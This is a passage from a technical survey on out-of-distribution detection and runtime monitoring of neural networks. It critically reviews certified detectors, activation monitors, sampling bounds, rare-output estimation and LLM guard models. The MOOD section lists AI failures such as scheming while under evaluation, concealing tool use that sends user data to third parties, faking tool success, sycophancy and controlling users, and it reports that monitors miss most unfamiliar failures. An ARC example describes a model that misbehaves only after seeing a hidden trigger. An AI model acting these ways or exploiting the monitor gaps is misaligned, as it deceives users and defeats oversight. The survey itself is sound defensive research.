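ProoD also has a guarantee far from the data. The discriminator's last hidden units can't be negative, and all its output weights are negative. If at least one of these units keeps growing along a ray, p(i|x) tends to 0 and the confidence tends to 1/M. The proof doesn't cover rays on which none of them grows. Meinke and colleagues searched for directions in which the confidence stays high, but it eventually fell in all 100 directions the search produced.

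The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 classifiers tested on house numbers, with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. They retrained GOOD with a different collection of outliers.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, unmodified | AUROC, after attack | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
| ACET | 93.4% | 0.993 | 0.046 | 0 |
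| ATOM | 93.6% | 0.944 | 0.241 | 0 |
| GOOD80 | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

ProoD's true worst-case AUROC lies between 0.533 and 0.541, so a stronger verifier could hardly improve the guarantee. That AUROC is only slightly better than random scoring, which would give about 0.5. GOOD80 may resist attacks better, but it loses more than seven points of accuracy. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the highest AUROC ProoD guaranteed on any of the four test datasets was 0.225. Its guarantees were higher on larger photographs of nine types of animals, between 0.527 and 0.674.

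### DISTRO: adding a denoiser

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) puts a diffusion denoiser in front of ProoD's classifier. The resulting system, DISTRO, adds noise to the image, removes it in one step and classifies the result. The discriminator still receives the original image, so the guaranteed AUROC barely changes. Averaged over several unfamiliar datasets, it was 0.595 for DISTRO and 0.596 for ProoD.

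The AUROC under attack rose from 0.642 to 0.832. Part of this gain may come from weaker attacks, since the denoiser's random noise also disturbs the gradients that attackers use.

Franco and colleagues also derive a guarantee for any classifier, based on averaging its output over many noisy copies of the image. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged confidence can change by at most √(2/π)/σ per unit of Euclidean distance, which is 6.65 for σ = 0.12. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 moves it a distance of 0.55, so the bound on the rise in confidence is 3.7, which is useless because confidence never exceeds 1. The guarantee is informative only for smaller changes, and it applies only to the averaged classifier, whose output the system has to estimate from samples.

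For this second guarantee, Franco and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.890 for DISTRO. However, they gave a score of 0 to every image whose averaged confidence was too low for their certificate. This counts such outliers as safely rejected without proof that they are, so 0.890 is not a true lower limit.

### Guarantees at a fixed threshold

Defining an accepted region requires a threshold, and the certified methods do much worse at a fixed threshold than expected from their AUROCs. Franco and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of normal CIFAR-10 images and measured the share of unfamiliar images accepted, again allowing changes of up to 0.01 per pixel.

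| Method | Accepted, unmodified | Accepted after attack | Proved upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 4.7% | 70.3% | 100% |
| GOOD80 | 30.0% | 47.6% | 72.5% |
| ProoD | 5.5% | 86.5% | 100% |
| DISTRO | 5.3% | 34.6% | 100% |

At this threshold, the interval bounds proved rejection for essentially none of the outliers with ProoD or DISTRO. With GOOD80, they proved it for about 28%, but GOOD80 accepted 30% of the outliers even without an attack. Meinke and colleagues had acknowledged in 2021 that no method at the time, including theirs, could usefully limit the share of outliers accepted.

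In Franco and colleagues' second comparison, where all methods use the same architecture, the proved upper limit of 0% for ATOM must be wrong, because ATOM accepted 8.7% of the unmodified images.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The certified results above date from 2019 to 2023. Stoica and colleagues' detector, ROSS, improves resistance to known attacks. It scores many noisy copies of an image, takes the median, and raises the result if the median is high enough and the scores vary little. Its reported AUROCs are up to 40 percentage points higher than those of earlier methods, but these experiments don't rule out a better attack.

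*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents a detector that provably rejects every adversarial example within a set Euclidean distance, though it also raises some false alarms. The guarantee covers altered versions of normal images that would mislead the classifier, so it complements guarantees about outliers.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows why it matters exactly what a certificate guarantees. It studies detectors that keep adapting during use, and certifies limits on their false alarms and on contamination of their stored examples. In a test, an attacker moved the features of outliers towards those of normal inputs. The certified limits held at every attack strength, but the share of outliers detected fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

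### Abnormal inputs without a guarantee

GOOD and ProoD give a separate guarantee for a small ball around each chosen outlier. These balls, like the boxes that verifiers check around test images, are far too small to cover the space of all images. CCU covers everything beyond a certain distance from the data, but it gives no useful guarantee for unfamiliar photographs close to the data.

A proof that the detector rejects every abnormal input would first need a definition of "abnormal". This is as hard to define as a "reasonable" input, for which Qin and colleagues could not find a definition.

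### When can an algorithm learn to detect outliers?

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study mathematically whether more training data could replace a definition. An algorithm receives labelled normal examples, but no outliers, and produces a rule that classifies normal inputs and flags the rest. Detection is learnable if the rule's expected error approaches that of the best available rule as the number of examples grows. The same rate must hold for every pair of normal and outlier distributions under consideration.

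They prove that no algorithm can achieve this for all possible pairs, because the two distributions may overlap. Suppose normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of the inputs the detector receives in use are outliers. If the outliers lie between 2 and 3, the best rule accepts everything from 0 to 1. If they are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, an input in that range is ten times as likely to be an outlier as to be normal, so the best rule rejects the range. The training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm can't use them to choose the right rule.

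Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection based on fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, an algorithm could in principle be trained on practically all the normal inputs and accept only those. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 10^1888 possible MNIST-sized images, so memorising them is impractical.

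The results are more favourable when only finitely many normal distributions are possible, which Fang and colleagues consider realistic because developers have finitely many datasets. In this case, a detector can be learned if and only if one rule is close to the best for all the outlier distributions that could accompany the normal data. A single rule is needed because the training data don't show which outliers will come.

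Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the normal ones in both content and style, as house numbers differ from animal photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are a less clear case. They have no classes in common, but their photographs are similar in style and some of their classes are closely related, such as trucks and pickup trucks. Fang and colleagues advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

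*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker, non-uniform definition of learning. Roughly, this definition lets the amount of data needed depend on the particular problem, so a developer may not know in advance how much is enough. The positive results limit only the expected error on outliers from a distribution fixed beforehand. They don't cover an adversary who inspects the trained detector before choosing an input.

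## What do run-time monitoring and testing establish about accepted inputs?

For most image classifiers, nobody can yet prove a property for every accepted input, so engineers rely on testing samples and on monitoring the system in use. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, ask what such evidence would have to show. They argue that the usual detection metrics don't support a safety claim, and they propose two requirements for the accepted region A:

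- A lies inside the intended operating domain. If a car isn't meant to drive in snow, its detector should accept no images of snow.
- A lies inside the set of inputs on which the network is certain.

Neither the operating domain nor the set of inputs on which the network is reliable contains the other. If the domain covers only clear weather, a network may be reliable on a snowy street, which is outside the domain, and unreliable on a half-hidden cyclist inside it. Engineers therefore have to check the two requirements separately. They count how many inputs from outside the domain the detector accepts, and they check the network's answers on accepted inputs.

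Cheng and colleagues expect formal proofs of these requirements to be difficult and propose statistical hypothesis tests instead. A proof would need a formula for "no snow", whereas a test only needs people who can label sampled images. They discuss three practical problems:

- **Sampling:** They suggest using everything a fleet of cars records over a long period, such as a year, including conditions outside the domain. A manufacturer could collect this while the system only assists a human driver. The proposal assumes that the cameras work correctly, so the sample wouldn't cover broken sensors, one of the main reasons for having a detector.
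- **Measuring certainty:** A network's own confidence can be too high. They would instead check whether it answers correctly on the input and on randomly perturbed copies.
- **Specifying the domain:** If the domain is "Munich", a standard detector is unlikely to tell its streets from those of other German cities. Weather or the appearance of pedestrians would be easier to check.

The second requirement isn't enough. Suppose a network is certain about a million inputs and wrong on 1,000 of them, an error rate of 0.1%. If the detector accepts only 10,000 of these inputs, including all 1,000 errors, the error rate among accepted inputs is 10%. Engineers have to measure the error rate on accepted inputs directly, as Cheng and colleagues also suggest.

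### Monitors that store past activations

Researchers in formal verification have built several detectors that describe normal inputs with simple sets of activations. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), record which ReLU units in a chosen layer are on:

1. Run the training images through the network and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each class, store the layer's on-off patterns as strings of ones and zeros.
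3. Add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ places.
4. In operation, accept an input if its pattern belongs to the set for the class that the network predicts.

If a layer has four units, the stored patterns are 1100 and 1110, and γ is 1, the monitor accepts eight of the 16 possible patterns. Larger layers have too many patterns to list, so the monitor stores the accepted ones in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that represents a set of bit strings.

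The patterns don't record how strongly each unit responds, so activations of (1, 2) and (1,000, 2,000) give the same pattern. Using several bits per unit would record more, but the survey *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that the number of differing bits then loses its physical meaning. If 00, 01, 10 and 11 stand for four rising levels, moving from the second level to the third changes two bits, while moving from the first to the third changes only one.

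In *Outside the Box* (2019), Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling store ranges of values instead. For each class, they collect the activation vectors of correctly classified inputs, group nearby vectors into clusters, and draw the smallest possible box around each cluster. The monitor accepts an input if its activations lie in one of the boxes for the predicted class. If the monitor covers several layers, this must hold at every layer.

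Suppose a class has the activation vectors (1, 2), (2, 1), (8, 9) and (9, 8). A single box around them has an area of 64 and contains (5, 5), which is far from all four. Splitting the vectors into two clusters gives two boxes, each with an area of 1, and neither contains (5, 5). The method adds clusters until the relative improvement in the grouping falls below a set limit.

Other shapes could fit the activations more closely than boxes. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) considered more general flat-sided shapes but used boxes because a monitor has to be quick to build and check and take little memory to store. Checking a box over 100 units takes at most 200 comparisons.

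In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each unit's activation for each class, and use the interval from μ − 2σ to μ + 2σ. If the activations are Gaussian, about 95% of a unit's normal values lie inside its interval. The monitor accepts an input if enough units are inside their intervals. Requiring all of them to be inside would reject too many normal inputs, since with 80 independent units only about 2% would pass.

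They trained classifiers on some of the classes in four image collections and used the remaining classes as unfamiliar inputs. They then set the number of units required so that the false alarm rate was similar to that of the box monitor. The Gaussian monitor's detection rate was mostly similar or better, and clearly better on CIFAR-10. On handwritten digits, the choice of layers made a large difference:

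| Monitored layers (of eight) | Unfamiliar digits detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.6% | 8.7% |
| 8 | 73.5% | 6.4% |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 79.5% | 7.5% |
| 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 80.0% | 9.8% |

Even the best combination missed one unfamiliar digit in five. The false alarm figures are also hard to interpret. The paper defines the rate as the share of rejected inputs that were normal, but calls it the type-1 error, which is the share of normal inputs that were rejected.

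In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022) apply a later version of the monitor to a network that locates objects in street scenes. Because one image can contain objects of many classes, this version uses the same intervals for all images. It sets the threshold by conformal calibration on 100 held-out images. The researchers present monitoring as a substitute for verification, which they consider infeasible for networks of industrial size. The monitor checks the current input instead of proving something about all inputs.

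### From simple activation sets to input space

Boxes do have an advantage for verification, because a verifier can use them directly as input sets. The verifier needs one proof per box to check the rest of the network for every activation vector in that box, and, as with a flow trained on features, it doesn't have to compute the preimage.

The Gaussian monitor's voting rule removes much of this advantage. If the monitor checks 40 units and requires 36 to be inside their intervals, the other four can take any value. There are 91,390 ways to choose those four, so the accepted set in feature space is a union of that many unbounded boxes.

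None of these monitors accepts a simple region of input space, because the set of inputs mapped into a box can be as fragmented and unbounded as the set mapped into an ellipsoid. Like the runway monitor's four intervals, a box can also contain combinations of ordinary values that never occurred together in the training data.

### Errors that a perfect detector misses

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector, and it still let errors through. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the SVHN house numbers as normal data, and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with adversarial attacks. They tested each pairing on two network architectures, for a total of 54 tests.

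The detector missed a median of more than 7% of the network's errors in the 18 tests with new classes, and it did worse on altered and attacked images. The network still classified many of those images correctly, so a larger share of its errors were on normal images, which the detector always accepts. The detector also rejected the altered images that the network classified correctly.

The share of errors a detector misses depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network with 93.7% accuracy classifies 10,000 normal images and makes 630 errors. If we add 10,000 images from new classes, all of them errors, a perfect out-of-distribution detector misses 630 of 10,630 errors, or 5.9%. If we add only 1,000, it misses 630 of 1,630, or 38.7%. In both cases, the error rate among accepted inputs is 6.3%. This rate is the one that matters for a claim about accepted inputs,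 and even perfect detection doesn't lower it below the network's error rate on normal data.

Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch, and doing so changed the ranking of the six monitors in their comparison. The box monitor caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of out-of-distribution images.

They also recommend leaving misclassified training images out when fitting a monitor, as the original box monitor does. Such images are often outliers, and including them makes the boxes larger. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%. With or without them, about 68% of rejected inputs were real errors.

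### How many samples does a failure rate need?

Suppose the guarded network fails on a share p of accepted inputs. The chance that n independent accepted inputs contain no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

This chance is 5% when pn = ln 20, which is about 3. So if a test on n accepted inputs finds no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million accepted inputs without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

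Someone also has to determine whether the output was acceptable for each of the three million inputs. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces three million frames in about 28 hours, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they don't count as independent samples. If engineers change the network or the detector because of the test results, they need new samples.

As with the island around 10 in the earlier Gaussian example, the bound does not rule out failures in rare parts of A. Suppose the network fails on every input in a region that has a probability of one in a billion. Three million samples have a 99.7% chance of missing that region. If a broken sensor later makes 1% of inputs fall there, the failure rate will be at least 1%.

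We can extend the bound to other conditions if we know how much the distribution can change. If no set of accepted inputs becomes more than c times as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate is at most 3c/n. In the sensor example, the region becomes ten million times as likely, so the bound rises from one in a million to ten, which is useless because a probability can't exceed one. If someone chooses inputs deliberately, c has no limit, because they need only one accepted input on which the network fails.

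### Probabilities too small to sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on AI safety, has studied how to estimate failure probabilities without needing so many samples. The problem is to estimate

P( C(M(x)) = 1 ), where x is drawn from D.

Here M is the model, D is a stated distribution of inputs, and C is a rule that returns 1 for outputs with a specified property. To apply this to a network guarded by a detector, we could let M output the detector's score and the network's answer, and let C return 1 when the detector accepts the input and the answer is unacceptable. Dividing the result by the probability of acceptance gives the failure rate among accepted inputs.

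The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest a catastrophic action. Testers might search for inputs that trigger such an action and find none, even though the search had a small chance of finding one. The aim is to estimate that chance without first finding such an input.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on small transformers, the type of network used in large language models. These models read a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predict the next one. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a model would predict a particular token when its input came from one of eight simple distributions. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, and chose tokens with probabilities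 between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The estimation methods could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

One way to estimate the probability of a rare event is importance sampling, which draws inputs from another distribution q under which the event is more common. Each input that produces the event is weighted by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. Suppose the inputs follow a standard Gaussian and the network fails on inputs above 5, which occur with probability about 2.9 × 10^−7. If we sample from a Gaussian with mean 5 instead, half of the samples are failures. After weighting, 1,000 samples give an estimate with a typical relative error of about 8%.

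But q has to cover all the failures. If the network also fails below −5, the true probability is twice as high, but samples from around 5 will practically never reach the second region. The estimate will then be half the true value, and the error can't be detected from the samples.

Wu and Hilton used two gradient-based methods to find a good q. The first treats each position in the input separately and favours tokens that make the target more likely. The second takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that have an effect only in combination.

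These methods fail when triggering inputs are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate as 2^−256 by treating the output bits as random.

Activation extrapolation is an attempt to use this kind of reasoning. The main version splits each activation vector from just before the model's output into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so that 65,000 real vectors give about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. This works well only if the two parts are independent and both substantially affect whether the model produces that token.

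The table shows the average error over the eight distributions, measured as r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An exact estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7.

| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Activation extrapolation | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
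| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but these figures overstate how usable all the methods are. The raw estimates were often zero, which would give an infinite error, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer generally wouldn't have those true probabilities.

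Parulekar and Liu used an error measure that also works for estimates of zero. On the same models, they found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate their probabilities. Their own method breaks a rare event into more common steps. For example, eight steps with a probability of 0.1 each give 10^−8. The method starts with many activation vectors, discards those furthest from producing the target token, copies the rest, and makes small random changes to the copies. It repeats this until the vectors produce the target token, then multiplies together the fractions of vectors that survived each step.

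This method did better than activation extrapolation on most measures that treat overestimates and underestimates alike. When underestimates counted more heavily, activation extrapolation did better because it tended to overestimate. Overestimating is safer when the estimate is meant to show that failures are rare. This method's estimates also depend on a fitted model of the activations, and were sometimes far too low where that model didn't match the real activations.

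ARC has also proposed modelling how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, for example by approximating it with a Gaussian at each layer. ARC gives an example where this fails. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), and the second computes h(x) again and checks whether the two results agree. They always agree, but a method that doesn't keep track of how the first result was computed would treat the two as independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of agreement.

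*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports better results for simpler networks, which are wide, untrained and have random weights. Its method calculates averages without running the network on samples and is substantially more efficient than sampling.

### The choice of input distribution

All these estimates depend on the input distribution D. Wu and Hilton drew each token independently, so even their "English" inputs were mostly random sequences of English words. One of their importance sampling methods requires this independence. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that activation extrapolation could also use other distributions, such as the output of a generative model.

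A developer could choose a broader distribution D to cover conditions that ordinary test data miss. Alignment Research Center suggests adding noise to the training data or using a process that testers designed to produce harmful cases. The broadest choice gives every possible input the same probability. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, each image then has a probability of about 10^−1888, so a true failure probability below that would mean that no accepted image causes a failure. But these methods estimate the failure probability without proving an upper limit, and an estimate of zero may only mean that the search missed failures.

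Almost all images drawn from a uniform distribution are noise, so a low failure rate under it is weak evidence about photographs. Narrower distributions are more realistic but can leave out the inputs that cause failures. ARC describes an AI system that behaves well until it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve later. If the testers can't produce that solution, their distribution may give it zero probability, and even an exact estimate of the failure rate would then miss the failure.

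## How do these ideas carry over to large language models?

A large language model reads a sequence of tokens and writes its response one token at a time. Gemma 2, used in several experiments below, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so there are about 10^1384 possible sequences of 256 tokens. Its attention layers multiply activations together, so the network isn't piecewise affine, and its accepted region doesn't split into convex pieces as a ReLU network's does.

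Because tokens are discrete, a language model gives each sequence a probability instead of a density. There is no volume to stretch, so the result doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates, as it does for images. But the probability shrinks with every added token, so detectors usually average over the length of the text. The standard measure is perplexity:

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

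where N is the number of tokens. If a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.83, as if the model had chosen among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means more normal text.

Language models also tend to assign high likelihood to simple inputs, as density models of images do to a plain grey image. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) found that the texts with the highest likelihood in one of their experiments were meaningless repetitions, such as "Nanaimo British Columbia" over and over.

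Other detectors measure how unusual a text's activations are, or its embedding, a vector that a separate network computes to represent the text's meaning.

The larger change is in what people want from the system. A network that finds runways only needs to process pictures of runways. People ask a language model new questions all the time, so a detector that rejects whatever is new will reject many questions the model could usefully answer.

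### MOOD: failures the monitor was not trained on

Developers often monitor a language model with a guard model, a classifier that reads a conversation and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether detectors of unusual text can catch failures that a guard model misses. Existing guard models are hard to test this way because their developers have already trained them on most known failures. The researchers therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations and held out seven kinds of failure for testing. They call the resulting benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

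In four of the test sets, the prompts themselves are unusual:

- **Jailbreaks:** prompts that get around a model's safety training.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant pretends that a function exists, or that a failed function call succeeded.
- **Hidden tool use:** the assistant conceals an action, such as sending a user's data to a third party.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with security holes.

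In the other three, ordinary prompts receive unusual responses:

- **Scheming:** the assistant notices that it is under evaluation and hides a harmful long-term plan.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user and reinforces false beliefs.
- **Controlling:** the assistant tries to control what the user does.

A language model used to check samples of the training data for these behaviours usually flagged less than 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives. The underlying models may still have been trained on descriptions of such failures during pretraining, before they were trained to classify conversations.

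Feng and colleagues tried four types of detector. The first takes the highest score from five guard models, in the hope that their scores will differ on unfamiliar conversations. The second uses the perplexity of a model fine-tuned on safe conversations. The third computes the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's last-layer activations from those of safe training conversations. The fourth prompts an instruction-following model to rate its certainty that the conversation is acceptable.

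They combined the guard model with a detector by adding the scores:

combined score = guard score + λ × detector score.

A higher score means a more suspicious conversation. The researchers chose the largest weight λ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so they could set it without examples of unfamiliar failures. A guard model's confidence that a conversation is safe can outweigh the conversation's strangeness. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the monitor flags scores above 6. It flags a conversation at distance 70 with a guard score of 0, but accepts one at distance 100 with a guard score of −5.

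The threshold flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged, for monitors based on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

| Test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
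| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that adding both detectors to the guard model raises average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. Those averages cover eight sets, one of which contains familiar unsafe conversations, and the guard model alone caught 90.8% of these. Over the seven unfamiliar sets, the average rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. The best combination still misses about three in five unfamiliar failures, including nearly all those that involve tools or code.

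Perplexity misses some failures because it is averaged over the whole conversation. A sycophantic response contains many surprising words, but a false claim about a function call may depend on only a few tokens, which barely change the average. The Mahalanobis detector is also limited by feature collapse. The guard model's activations vary mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe, and several unfamiliar kinds of failure lie on or near that line.

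The detectors also flag harmless inputs that are unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and kept the same thresholds. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with the Mahalanobis distance. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector reduced the false alarms to 7.6% and left average recall unchanged. This fix requires the developer to find and check each kind of unfamiliar harmless input first. It also enlarges the accepted region, which may then include harmful Swahili conversations. The benchmark doesn't contain any of these.

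Adding both detectors to a small guard model can make up for its size, but did so in only one of two model families. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a guard model about 20 times as large without them. In the Gemma family, the smallest model with both detectors reached 34.8%, compared with 40.4% for the largest without them.

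More varied training data helped with only some failures. The researchers trained a small Gemma guard model on six of the test sets and tested it on the seventh. It caught 70.2% of the scheming conversations, while separate models, each trained on one extra set, together caught 36.1%. The single model caught slightly fewer jailbreaks than the separate models did, 44.1% against 46.3%.

### Trust The Typical: modelling only safe text

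In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) present T3, a detector that learns only from safe text and rejects whatever departs from it. Their theory is that safe uses form a typical set and harmful ones fall outside it. They report state-of-the-art results across 18 benchmarks.

T3 turns each text into three vectors with three embedding models. For each vector, it takes four measurements based on balls that reach from a text to its k-th nearest neighbour:

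1. **Precision:** whether the new text lies in the ball around at least one safe reference text.
2. **Density:** how many of the reference texts' balls contain it.
3. **Recall:** the share of reference texts inside the new text's own ball, which reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new texts.
4. **Coverage:** whether that ball contains any reference text at all.

This gives 12 numbers per text. T3 fits a simple density model or a one-class support vector machine to the numbers from safe texts and rejects texts whose numbers are unusual.

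The last two measurements, recall and coverage, depend on which other texts arrive in the same batch, so a text can look more normal when a similar one is missing. Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, k is 1, and the reference texts lie at 0, 1 and 2. A new text at 5 arrives with texts at 1.4 and 5.2. Its nearest neighbour in the batch is 0.2 away, so its ball contains no reference text, and recall and coverage are both 0. Without the text at 5.2, the nearest neighbour is 3.6 away and the ball contains the reference text at 2, which raises recall to 1/3 and coverage to 1.

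T3 therefore has no fixed accepted region for single inputs. Its accuracy also depends mostly on the batch measurements. In tests on four benchmarks, with the detector set to catch 95% of harmful texts, it falsely rejected 21% to 35% of safe texts when it used only precision and density, which don't need a batch. With all four measurements, it falsely rejected less than 2%.

The next table gives this false alarm rate in the main comparison for the support vector version of T3 and its best competitor on each benchmark. The first three benchmarks contain toxic or hateful text, and the others contain harmful requests and attacks.

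| Benchmark | T3 | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4% | 66.9% |
| HarmBench | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| BeaverTails | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| XSTest | 87.6% | 73.8% |

T3 does very well on some benchmarks but loses on others, so the claim that it leads on all 18 is too strong. Ganguly and colleagues also leave the strongest competitor out of their headline comparisons. On the Davidson benchmark, they compare T3's 3.5% with 61.7% for the "best baseline", but their own results include 10.7% for Perspective API, a commercial service.

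A more serious problem is that the safe and harmful texts mostly come from different sources. The safe ones are instructions and conversations from datasets for training assistants, while many of the harmful ones are social media posts, so a detector could separate them by style without recognising harm. The tests on specialised topics have the same weakness. T3 distinguishes harmful prompts about code from general safe prompts with an AUROC above 0.99, but a detector that rejected every prompt about code would also do this. These tests don't measure how often T3 rejects harmless text of an unfamiliar kind, where MOOD's Mahalanobis monitor did badly.

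Performance drops when the sources are more similar. OR-Bench contains toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. After training on 3,500 of the harmless prompts, the better version of T3 falsely rejected 22.2% of the remaining harmless ones, while the guard model LlamaGuard rejected 14.8%. Ganguly and colleagues also tried to separate preferred from rejected responses in HH-RLHF, the collection that supplied MOOD's prompts, but every method performed at about chance. They say this is because even the preferred responses contain much toxic content and closely resemble the rejected ones. Yet their appendix lists HH-RLHF among the four sources of T3's "safe" training data in the main tests.

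T3, however, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on attacks that disguise harmful requests as a student's questions. It is also fast enough for continuous use, adding about 6% to generation time on 5,000 prompts when it checks every 20 tokens.

MOOD gives the more realistic estimate for unfamiliar failures in an assistant's behaviour. Three of its test sets use prompts from the same distribution as the training data, so a detector can't succeed by recognising a different kind of prompt. The two papers are consistent, since a detector that is very sensitive to a text's source would do well on most of T3's benchmarks and also flag nearly all the Swahili conversations.

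### Domain certification

MOOD and T3 report only test results. Emde and colleagues prove a result that holds for every possible prompt by limiting the responses instead of the prompts. Their example is a health chatbot that should never explain how to commit tax fraud, whatever a user types.

Let L(y|x) be the probability that a large language model gives response y to prompt x. The researchers train a second, much smaller model G only on text from the intended domain. This guide model gives each response a probability G(y) without reading the prompt. Their algorithm, VALID, works as follows:

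1. Sample a response y from L(·|x), and let N be its length in tokens.
2. Compute log₂ [L(y|x) / G(y)].
3. If the result is at most kN, return y. The constant k sets how strict the filter is.
4. Otherwise, discard y and try again, up to T times in total. If every attempt fails, decline to answer.

Call the complete system M. The bound follows from the acceptance rule. Consider one particular response y. If it fails the test in step 3, M never returns it. If it passes, then

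L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) G(y).

The chance of sampling y in any one attempt is L(y|x), so it is at most the right-hand side. M has at most T attempts, and adding up their probabilities gives

M(y|x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y) for every prompt x.

If a forbidden response has 20 tokens and G gives each a probability of 0.001, then G(y) is 10^−60. With k = 5 and T = 1, the bound is 2^100 × 10^−60, or about 10^−30. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes L produce this response 90% of the time, the filter discards it every time, because 0.9 is far above the limit. The response can pass the filter only with prompts for which L is extremely unlikely to produce it. For an ordinary medical answer whose tokens each have probability 0.05 under G, the bound exceeds 1 and so restricts nothing.

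The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so the proof needs no description of the accepted prompts, and no verifier has to analyse either network. The proof also holds for jailbreaks nobody has invented yet, and would hold for any other language model in place of L. The filter is a likelihood-ratio detector applied to responses, and the random sampling turns its threshold into a limit on probability.

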